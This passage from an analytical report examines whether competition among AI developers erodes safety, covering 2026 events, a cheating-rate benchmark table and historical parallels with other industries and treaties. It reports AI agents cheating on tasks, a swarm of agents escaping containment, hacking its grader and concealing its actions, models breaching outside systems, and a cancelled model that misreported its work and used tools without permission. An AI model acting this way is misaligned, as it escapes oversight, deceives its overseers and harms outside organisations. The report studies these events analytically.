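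The AI industry also funds opposing sides in elections. Leading the Future, a political group that wants a single national standard instead of separate state rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who accused AI companies of hypocrisy. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

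Some of the people who profit from AI are paying these sums to prevent rules, so they are partly defending the race, and the industry doesn't look desperate for someone to stop it. They could reply that a state law doesn't bind Chinese developers and might only handicap American ones. Anthropic's support for regulation is imperfect evidence of good intentions, because a rule that it already follows would cost its rivals more.

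### Same pressure, different models

If competition determined how safe AI systems are, companies in the same race should produce similar ones. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. The results include:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
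| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The small differences at the top may not mean much. If every scenario had the same number of runs, each would account for 4% of the total, so one unlucky scenario could explain why Fable did worse than Astra, though it couldn't explain Grok's result.

Tests can also miss cheating. UK AISI, the British government's institute for testing AI, used an automated monitor for a similar comparison and treats its figures as lower bounds. But Gray Swan would have had to miss more than 98% of Astra's cheating for Astra to actually cheat as often as Grok.

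The results show that companies have some choice, at least about this kind of behaviour. OpenAI is under intense commercial pressure and still produced a model that rarely cheats. But a company's values can't explain the whole pattern. Google made both Neon and Flash, with the same shareholders, managers and competitors, yet the two models' cheating rates differ by 55 percentage points. Flash belongs to an older generation and a cheaper product line, so age, size and cost may matter as much as the company's attitude to safety.

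The three models that cheat least in the table are also the three that Artificial Analysis ranks highest overall, but this doesn't show that the market rewards safety. More capable models may cheat less because they can finish more tasks honestly, and richer companies may be able to afford both capability and safety. To find a market reward, we would need to see customers pay more for an honest model than for an equally capable one that cheats. Even that reward might not reduce the risk of losing control of AI, because customers can hardly judge that risk.

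We can't compare the AI industry with a similar one that has no competition, and safety would have changed between 2023 and 2026 even without competition as models became more capable. The share sales could provide a better test, because they will change investor pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic but not on Google, which has been public since 2004. If the two companies' safeguards weaken after the sales while Google's don't, investor pressure will be a likely cause. The test will work only if outsiders can see the safeguards, which the sales might make easier because public companies have to tell their shareholders about serious risks.

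## Case study: the attempt to slow AI development in late 2026

In September 2026, the heads of several competing AI companies said that AI was advancing too fast. If competitors can't restrain themselves, little should have come of this. Public statements are easy to make, so the test is whether any company accepted a commitment it would lose a lot by breaking, and whether development slowed.

### The break-ins

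That summer, AI models had escaped from tests and entered the computer systems of real companies. In the worst case, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes how the agents organised themselves to break out of a contained environment so that they could cheat on their tasks, and how they concealed what they were doing. Amodei adds that they attacked targets unrelated to the task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance.

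Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta disclosed a similar incident. Anthropic's review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, attributes the internet access to a configuration mistake. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models discounted the evidence that they weren't. Unlike OpenAI's agents, they didn't try to hide anything.

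Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, so the break-ins are a good test of Tan's prediction that a limited disaster won't calm a race. The immediate response was modest. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. Pausing a test of what a model can do doesn't delay the training of the next model, though OpenAI's two-week pause in training that August did cause a short delay.

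### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had worked as a researcher there and at OpenAI for three years, and said both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

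Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. This makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing for Anthropic. He still had shares in OpenAI, but he criticised that company just as harshly.

His testimony is weaker evidence that competition had already made Anthropic less safe. He told Mills that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about the future, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Although he has worked inside the industry, he was repeating the structural argument there rather than reporting an observation that confirms it.

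Coxon also said that Anthropic sometimes seemed to have "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead. In a trust dilemma, paranoia alone can cause a race. In the example at the start of this report, a developer should pace if its rival is more than 50% likely to do so. Suppose the real chance is 60%, but each developer thinks it is 40%. Both will race because of a mistake that better information could correct. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would race even if their estimates were correct.

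### Amodei's call for slower progress

Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons why he had changed his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which had convinced him that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He thought such a swarm might exist within 6 to 12 months.

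He also explained that companies would use more time to study their models. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do misbehave in revealing ways, so he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is plausible if alignment is only moderately hard.

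His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

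Anthropic immediately committed to outside evaluators, a step that didn't require it to slow down, but Amodei made limits on speed conditional on what other companies did. Martin describes the companies' position as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But if an assurance would be enough, the companies are in a trust dilemma, because in a prisoner's dilemma they would need a rule with penalties. Amodei's essay is consistent with either dilemma, since in both a company would welcome a rule that binds everyone.

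Within 24 hours, leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed a letter calling for restraint. The letter is evidence about expert opinion, but it is weak evidence about whether competitors can cooperate, because most scientists don't lose customers by signing.

AI shares fell that week because investors took the talk of a slowdown seriously. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The delay postponed pressure from public shareholders, but OpenAI was still seeking the money it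 needed to keep building.

### A model that OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision was about safety. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

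OpenAI gave up a more capable product without any agreement with its rivals, which counts against the view that no company will hold back alone. But it had a commercial reason too, since customers don't want an agent that lies about its work. The delay was also short. OpenAI turned to improving the safety of its next models, and GPT-6.2 Astra was available by 18 November, at most about seven weeks after the cancelled model could have appeared in October. In Gray Swan's comparison, the new model cheated less than any of its competitors. OpenAI's decision is therefore good evidence that a company can fix a fault its customers would notice, but weaker evidence that a company would accept a long delay to protect everybody else.

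### The White House accord

President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown. On 29 September he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the name he now prefers for AI. The executives came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI companies use. Mascellino lists the four layers of control that companies should have:

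1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
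4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But the accord includes no penalties, no limit on the speed of AI development and no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, Basu reports.

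The audits are less demanding than they may sound, because if a company sets itself a weak control, an auditor can truthfully report that the control works. The meetings on standards could solve this, but only if the companies choose strict standards. In Gan's model, even good audits wouldn't stop the labs from racing.

The accord could still make a later agreement easier, because outside evaluators could catch cheating early, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. This would work only if companies let the evaluators share what they find.

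Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Public opinion would have allowed him to go further. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

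People who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest personal donations of 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political group that supports Trump, The Straits Times reports. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million. These donations don't by themselves show that the industry paid for the government's inaction. Brockman later joined Altman in asking for limits on superintelligence, so the donors may want different things at different times. Trump had also made American dominance in AI part of the legacy he wanted, which would give him a reason to resist limits even without donations.

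### Talks with China

Trump had met China's president, Xi Jinping, a few days earlier. Their governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. If an AI agent from one country breaks into computers in the other, a hotline could help officials establish that it was an accident and not an attack. That would reduce the risk of war, but it would not slow AI development. By 2 October Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

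The usual argument against an American slowdown is that China would take advantage of it. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, calls this "a self-serving con". Hyams used to run the jobs website Indeed and now sits on the board of a political group that supports limits on AI. He points out that Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and that much of their progress comes from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). He expects Chinese companies to slow down if American companies do.

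He is probably right that Chinese developers would slow down somewhat, but the American lead depends on how much. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and develops AI at half its usual speed for a year. If all Chinese progress depends on copying American progress, the lead will still be six months. If half of it does, the lead will shrink to three months. If Chinese progress is independent, the lead will disappear.

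Hyams also notes that the Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell AI chips to China again, which is strange if the two countries are in an existential race. This makes it harder to argue that rivalry with China left Washington no choice, though it doesn't prove that the fear of China is insincere, since governments are often inconsistent.

China's government seemed to be moving towards stricter rules. In September the head of its Ministry of State Security argued that AI threatened the Communist Party's rule and called for more control. On 3 November the country's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned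 that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

These statements count against the idea that a country that is behind must ignore safety to catch up. However, China had only announced a plan to write laws, and those laws might mainly protect the party from its citizens. Neither government had offered to limit how fast its companies develop AI.

### Evaluators inside the companies

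On 15 October Anthropic kept its September promise. *An update on independent evaluators* describes how the company gave six people from METR access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they can publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

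Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. The comparison is only partly right, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can punish the bank. METR can embarrass Anthropic by publishing its findings, but it can't fine the company or stop it from training a model.

On 5 November, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

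A month after its chief executive called for slower progress, Anthropic was moving much faster than before. OpenAI was also automating more of its research. It estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that in October its agents finished 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

The September statements may still have had an effect despite these measurements. METR compared October with a period that ended a year earlier, so its estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic had slowed down since the summer or would otherwise have gone faster. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. That is a sensible reason for secrecy in a race, but it means outsiders can't check the most important part of the assessment.

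### Proposals for limits

Amodei's second essay, in November, outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The first three would mostly give outsiders more information, while the last two would restrict development itself, which the accord doesn't do. Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI as infeasible and undesirable. He says Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the framework voluntarily and hopes to formalise these steps.

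He also admits a tension in his strategy. Anthropic can more easily persuade other companies to copy its good practices when it is ahead, but staying ahead speeds up the whole field. The strategy gives a company a reason to race, and a law requiring everyone to adopt the same practices would remove that reason.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limit would rise over time, but a company could pass each stage only by showing that it had adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. This resembles the safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which rises as safety research advances and which firms can safely follow. Companies could still race to the limit, but they would have to stop there.

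Such an agreement needs a measure of ability that everyone accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

For example, a model that gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better. The measure is attractive because it's a single number that companies can compute on the same text.

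Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a perplexity limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. This can make a model a much better agent without making it better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the limit could keep making its models more powerful.

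Kaplan's objection is serious, because limiting the wrong quantity could move development towards methods that are harder to measure. But he was disputing the measure, not the idea of a limit. A company that cared only about winning would not usually publish figures about its models and help a rival design a rule that would bind them both. By 5 December, though, neither company had accepted a numerical limit.

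### Whose interests a slowdown would serve

People have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants rules that keep out smaller competitors. Amodei mentions this charge in his first essay, where he also says that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A cartel would also want to slow down without losing commercial advantage. For example, if three leading companies each spend $20 billion a year on training and agree to halve it, each saves $10 billion a year and keeps its place in the ranking, while customers wait longer for better products.

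The best answer to the suspicion of a cartel is that a speed limit at the frontier lets everyone behind it catch up, whereas a cartel's leaders would want to keep competitors behind. A rule protects the leaders if it also burdens companies far from the frontier. For example, a large company could easily afford a compulsory $10 million audit, but a small one couldn't. The suspicion is therefore a good reason to check whom a rule covers, but not to reject every limit, because a rule can help the companies that asked for it and still make a catastrophe less likely.

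Other critics object to private companies deciding how fast AI should advance. The accord does little to satisfy them, since its signatories will write the standards. Amodei agrees that society must have a say and wants legislation. But while the federal government refuses to legislate, the companies' own restraint may be the only kind available, and the public can't vote the companies out if they choose the wrong pace.

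### How the predictions fared

By early December the companies had offered far more words than binding commitments:

| | What a company would lose by going back on it | Known effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Support for a slowdown | Some of its reputation | None |
| Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra | Not applicable, since OpenAI had already acted | A delay of weeks |
| The White House accord | Some of its reputation | None |
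| Embedded evaluators | More of its reputation, since the evaluators could speak out | None |
| Proposed laws and capability limits | Nothing yet | None |

Strict structural arguments like A. Nobody's implied that the companies would keep racing whatever their leaders said. Events largely matched this, since no company accepted a speed limit and the available measurements showed development accelerating. But these arguments accounted poorly for OpenAI cancelling a model on its own, and for both OpenAI and Anthropic letting in outsiders who could publish unwelcome findings. Tan's prediction about warning events was partly right. The break-ins changed what executives said and how closely they monitored their models, but did not visibly change how fast they built new ones.

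A shared scare brought rivals together quickly, as believers in coordination would have expected. Within twelve weeks they had moved from general statements to arguing about which number to limit. Believers in coordination would also have expected a limit eventually, but the talks had not produced one.

The lack of a binding limit is only weak evidence for the structural view, because both sides should have expected it over such a short period. Suppose the chance of no binding limit by December was 95% if the structural view is right and 85% if the coordination view is right, since laws and treaties usually take longer than three months. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now give the structural view a 53% chance. The cancelled model may be stronger evidence for the coordination view. If the chance of a cancellation was 10% under the structural view and 30% under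 the coordination view, the cancellation would lower the probability of the structural view from 50% to 25%. These numbers are made up, and a reader who thinks OpenAI cancelled the model for commercial reasons should move the 10% and 30% much closer together.

It is also too early to measure a slowdown. Developers spend months preparing a model, so they probably did much of the work on the models they released that autumn before Amodei's essay. The central structural claim, that somebody will always defect from an agreement to hold back, remains untested because no such agreement existed. If the companies sign one, their evaluators could help show whether any company would race even if it knew its rivals were keeping to the limit.

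## Historical comparisons: other industries, arms races and treaties

No AI company has yet faced a binding limit on how fast it develops AI, but people have long competed with dangerous technologies. Governments have opened nuclear power and aviation to more competition, competed to build weapons, and signed treaties that some of them secretly broke. These cases go back far enough for researchers to count accidents, wars and treaty violations.

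### Nuclear power

Until the late 1990s, utilities owned most US nuclear reactors and charged prices that regulators set to cover their costs. When electricity markets opened to competition, utilities transferred about half the reactors to companies that had to sell power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that changed hands with those that didn't. If safety was improving everywhere, both groups should have improved, so she looked for any extra change in the first group. An earlier version of the study, in Hausman's *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), gives these estimates of the extra change:

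| Measure | Effect of the transfer |
|---|---|
| Unplanned changes in power, a sign of a malfunction | −17% |
| Fires | −46% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the regulator | −35% |
| Workers' total exposure to radiation | −25% |

Most of these events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected several problems with the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply. The safety improvement is doubtful, but neither study found that competition made the reactors less safe.

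Hausman's explanation is that shutdowns cost competitive plants a lot of money. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $30 per megawatt-hour above its running costs, each idle day costs its owner $720,000. A regulated utility could pass some of that cost on to its customers, but a company selling at market prices can't.

This gives owners a reason to prevent the ordinary faults that stop a reactor, but not necessarily a reason to prevent a meltdown. According to Dubin and Rothwell's *Preparing for the Improbable*, the law in 1987 required about $660 million of insurance cover for damage outside the plant. That would pay for less than 1% of a $100 billion accident. Hausman (2014) warns in a summary of her study that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and that her explanation relies on a regulator strong enough to close unsafe plants.

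### Airlines

The United States began to deregulate its airlines in 1978. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991) reports that the accident rate per flight was 54% lower in the following ten years than in the ten years before. Accident rates had been falling at about the same pace since the 1950s, so the drop doesn't show that competition made flying safer.

Airlines that were short of money seem to have had more accidents. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the profits of 35 US airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their accidents in the following year. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate was 7.4% lower, or 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The effect was larger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, so differences in management between airlines don't fully explain it. It seemed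 strongest for smaller airlines, and she found no clear effect for the largest.

If competition after deregulation had cut every airline's profit margin by five percentage points, this result implies that the accident rate would have been about 5% higher than otherwise. That increase is small compared with the 54% fall, so competition could have made the improvement in safety slightly smaller.

Poverty may not fully explain poor safety, either. BYU describes a later study of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007, which found that airlines were safest when their profits were much better or much worse than in the recent past. A company close to its target may be more tempted to save on maintenance than one that has already missed it by a lot.

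New competitors were a bigger worry. Barnett and Higgins (1989), in *Airline Safety*, found that jet airlines founded after deregulation had 12 times the death risk per flight of established ones, and that this cut recent progress in safety by nearly half. But only three of the 19 newcomers had any passenger deaths, each in a single crash, and Rose reports that newcomers were no worse on most broader measures of accidents. Most of the newcomers had gone out of business by 1991. Scott Alexander's theory predicts that careless competitors will grow at the expense of careful ones. That didn't happen here, although Rose doesn't say that the newcomers failed because of safety.

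Passengers did little to punish airlines for crashes. Rose reports estimates that, after deregulation, an airline that had a crash lost traffic equal to 10 to 15% of a normal month's, mostly within two months, and the effect was barely significant. Regulation seems to have mattered more. In 1978 the Federal Aviation Administration tightened its rules for small commuter airlines, and their passenger death rate then fell by more than half.

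These airlines were flying existing aircraft, whereas AI companies are racing to build something new. Boeing's 737 MAX is a closer comparison. Boeing launched it in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus model and kept it similar to older 737s so that pilots wouldn't need expensive retraining. A single faulty sensor could cause its software to push the nose down. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the plane, and the crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Strict regulation and the threat of enormous losses prevented a third crash from the same cause, but not the original mistake.

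### Mortgages before 2008

Competition made American mortgage lenders less careful before the financial crisis, especially with subprime loans, which go to people with weak credit histories. Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2009), in *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, analysed more than 50 million loan applications from 2000 to 2006. Subprime lenders rejected fewer applicants in cities where they had more competitors, after adjusting for incomes, unemployment and house prices. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of competitors reduced the rejection rate by 3 percentage points. When new lenders entered a city, the existing ones also became less strict.

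The journal version of that paper, published in 2012, instead emphasizes rising demand for loans. A better test of competition came in 2004, when a federal regulator exempted national banks from state laws against predatory lending, while other lenders still had to obey them. Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2019), in *Partial deregulation and competition*, found that the exempt banks sold more loans with penalties for early repayment. In counties where those banks had a large share of the market, their rivals also began selling riskier loans, using features the state laws hadn't banned. An earlier draft, *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (2015), estimates that the rivals' loans became 3.5% more likely to default where this competition was strong.

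Jared Kaplan fears that companies would respond to a limit on perplexity much as the lenders did, by finding a way to compete that the limit doesn't cover.

Lenders could also mistake their risky loans for safe ones. Di Maggio and Kermani (2016), in *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust*, found that the extra lending after 2004 made late payments less common during the boom and more common in the bust. A bank that judged its new loans during the boom by how many borrowers were paying on time would have concluded that the loans were safe. Lenders also often didn't keep the loans. Dell'Ariccia, Laeven and Igan (2008), in the first version of their paper, found that lending standards fell more where lenders sold more of their mortgages to investors.

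### Why the industries differ

Four differences probably explain much of the contrast:

| | Does a failure hurt the company? | When does the failure show? | Who can make the company pay? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Yes, through lost sales | At once, for ordinary faults | Courts, up to a legal cap | A regulator that can close the plant |
| Airlines | Yes | At once | Courts and insurers | A regulator that can ground the planes |
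| Subprime lenders | Only partly, if they sell the loans | Often years later | Investors, if the lender survives | Several regulators with different rules |
| AI companies, if they lose control of a system | Yes, along with everyone else | Possibly too late | Nobody, if the loss is permanent | Mostly the companies themselves |

Many of the subprime lenders eventually went bankrupt because of their own failures. The risk of bankruptcy wasn't enough to make them careful, because the profits came before the losses.

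Ordinary AI faults are more like a reactor shutdown, because the developer quickly loses business over them. A hidden tendency to escape human control is more like a bad mortgage during a housing boom, because a product with that flaw can perform well for years and earn more than a safer one. The nuclear and airline studies are therefore good evidence that competition needn't make everyday AI products less reliable, but weak evidence that it won't make a catastrophe more likely.

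### How often arms races end in war

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether arms races cause wars. *Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) studied serious disputes between major powers and found that 82% of those that followed an arms race became wars, compared with 4% of the others. If AI races were equally likely to end in disaster, the case for expecting a catastrophe would be very strong.

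Other researchers soon criticised Wallace's data. The political scientist Steven Miller summarises the criticism in *simple tests for arms races war* (2025). Wallace never published his measure of an arms race, and it may have counted cases in which only one side was building up its forces. He also split each world war into many separate conflicts between pairs of countries, which made a few wars look like many independent ones.

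Diehl corrected for these problems in *Arms Races and Escalation* (1983) and found no clear relationship. In 1997, Susan Sample tried several measures and sets of disputes and found that arms races did go with war, though much less often than Wallace had thought. Miller gets a similar result with newer data on a broader set of rival countries, but warns that his measure of arms races is unfinished.

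| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 25% | No clear difference |
| Sample, 1997 (one of her tests) | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller, 2025 | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

By Sample's numbers, an arms race roughly triples the chance that a dispute becomes a war, but about three-quarters of disputes during arms races still don't become wars. Competition can therefore raise the risk of disaster without making disaster more likely than not.

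The 26% is the risk of war per dispute, not per arms race. If a race led to four disputes and each independently had a 26% chance of becoming a war, the chance of at least one war would be 70%. A race that led to no disputes wouldn't appear in the data.

It is also hard to tell whether arms races cause wars. Countries build weapons because they already distrust each other, and that distrust could also cause the war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. If distrust explains part of the link, ending an arms race would prevent fewer wars than Sample's figures suggest.

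The nuclear arms race is the most famous arms race that didn't end in a war between the rivals. UNIDIR's *Racing Towards Risk* (2025) describes 45 years in which the United States and the Soviet Union accumulated weapons without fighting each other directly, though there were highly dangerous moments and many proxy wars. If the annual risk of nuclear war had been 10%, the chance of avoiding one for 45 years would have been less than 1%. At an annual risk of 3% the chance would have been 25%, and at 1% it would have been 64%. So the absence of nuclear war is strong evidence that the annual risk wasn't very high, but it doesn't show that the risk was low enough to accept.

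All of this evidence is about war, which governments choose to start. It is relevant to the risk that an AI race leads the United States and China to fight, but is little help in judging whether either would lose control of its own AI.

### Races against imaginary rivals

American scientists began working on an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb wouldn't be ready in time to affect the war, and the German project stayed small. The Manhattan Project, meanwhile, grew to cost about $2 billion.

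By late 1944, Allied investigators had captured documents showing that Germany was not close to building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned this, but almost everyone else stayed, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan the following August. Einstein's later regret suggests that better information about Germany might have prevented the race in 1942. By 1944, however, the project was funded and well under way, and the United States was also at war with Japan.

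The "missile gap" was a similar mistake. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence warned that the Soviets could have 500 long-range missiles within about four years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably four, and the United States was already ahead.

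The United States kept building anyway, and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union was now behind, which was one reason it sent missiles to Cuba in 1962. If the race had been purely a trust dilemma, the satellite photographs should have calmed it. But military services, manufacturers and politicians had their own reasons to want missiles. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the best-informed studies of the Cold War found no tight link between one side's weapons and the other's response.

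People who doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence can point to both cases. Correcting a mistaken belief early could prevent a lot of danger, but correcting it after companies have spent trillions of dollars might change little. We also can't infer from two well-known mistakes how often fears about a rival are wrong. Governments sometimes make the opposite mistake, as when Western governments badly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme.

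### Three attempts at restraint

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs used in refrigerators and spray cans. They later agreed to end production altogether. Every country in the United Nations has joined the treaty, and production of the chemicals it covers has fallen by about 99%.

A. Nobody dismisses the limits on CFCs as a precedent because manufacturers had a substitute. That is partly true, but the substitutes still needed development. DuPont, the largest producer, had stopped most of its research on them around 1980 because they would cost more than CFCs and nobody had to buy them. It started again in 1986, when regulation looked likely. Expecting regulation therefore helped to produce the substitutes that made limiting CFCs affordable.

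Somebody did cheat on the treaty. Scientists measuring the air found that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising since about 2013, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. After they published in 2018 and 2019, the emissions fell again. The treaty survived because one cheat could do only limited damage before anyone noticed. How much harm a defector can do before others can respond may therefore matter more than whether somebody will always defect.

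Nuclear arms control achieved less. The United States and the Soviet Union began limiting long-range missiles in 1972, and in 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a class of shorter-range missiles. Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and the 1987 treaty also let inspectors visit bases and factories. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000. Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

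However, the superpowers reached these agreements only after building enough weapons to destroy each other many times over, and the agreements didn't last. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that several nuclear powers feel too threatened to consider disarming, and that their leaders believe disarming alone would destroy them politically. Governments have accepted limits that left them with plenty of weapons, but the leading powers have never agreed to give up those weapons.

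The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole category of weapons but has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the programme who defected in 1992, said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, although President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969.

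This is the best historical support for the claim that somebody will always defect. But the United States held back from biological weapons for decades without being able to check on its main rival, which no competitor would do if the strict version of the argument were right. It could hold back because it had nuclear weapons and expected little military benefit from biological ones.

A limit on frontier AI would share some features with each treaty:

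| | Ozone-destroying chemicals | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a substitute? | Yes, soon after the treaty | Not needed, since each side kept enough weapons | Nuclear weapons, for the superpowers | Existing models for businesses, but nothing for a state that wants to dominate |
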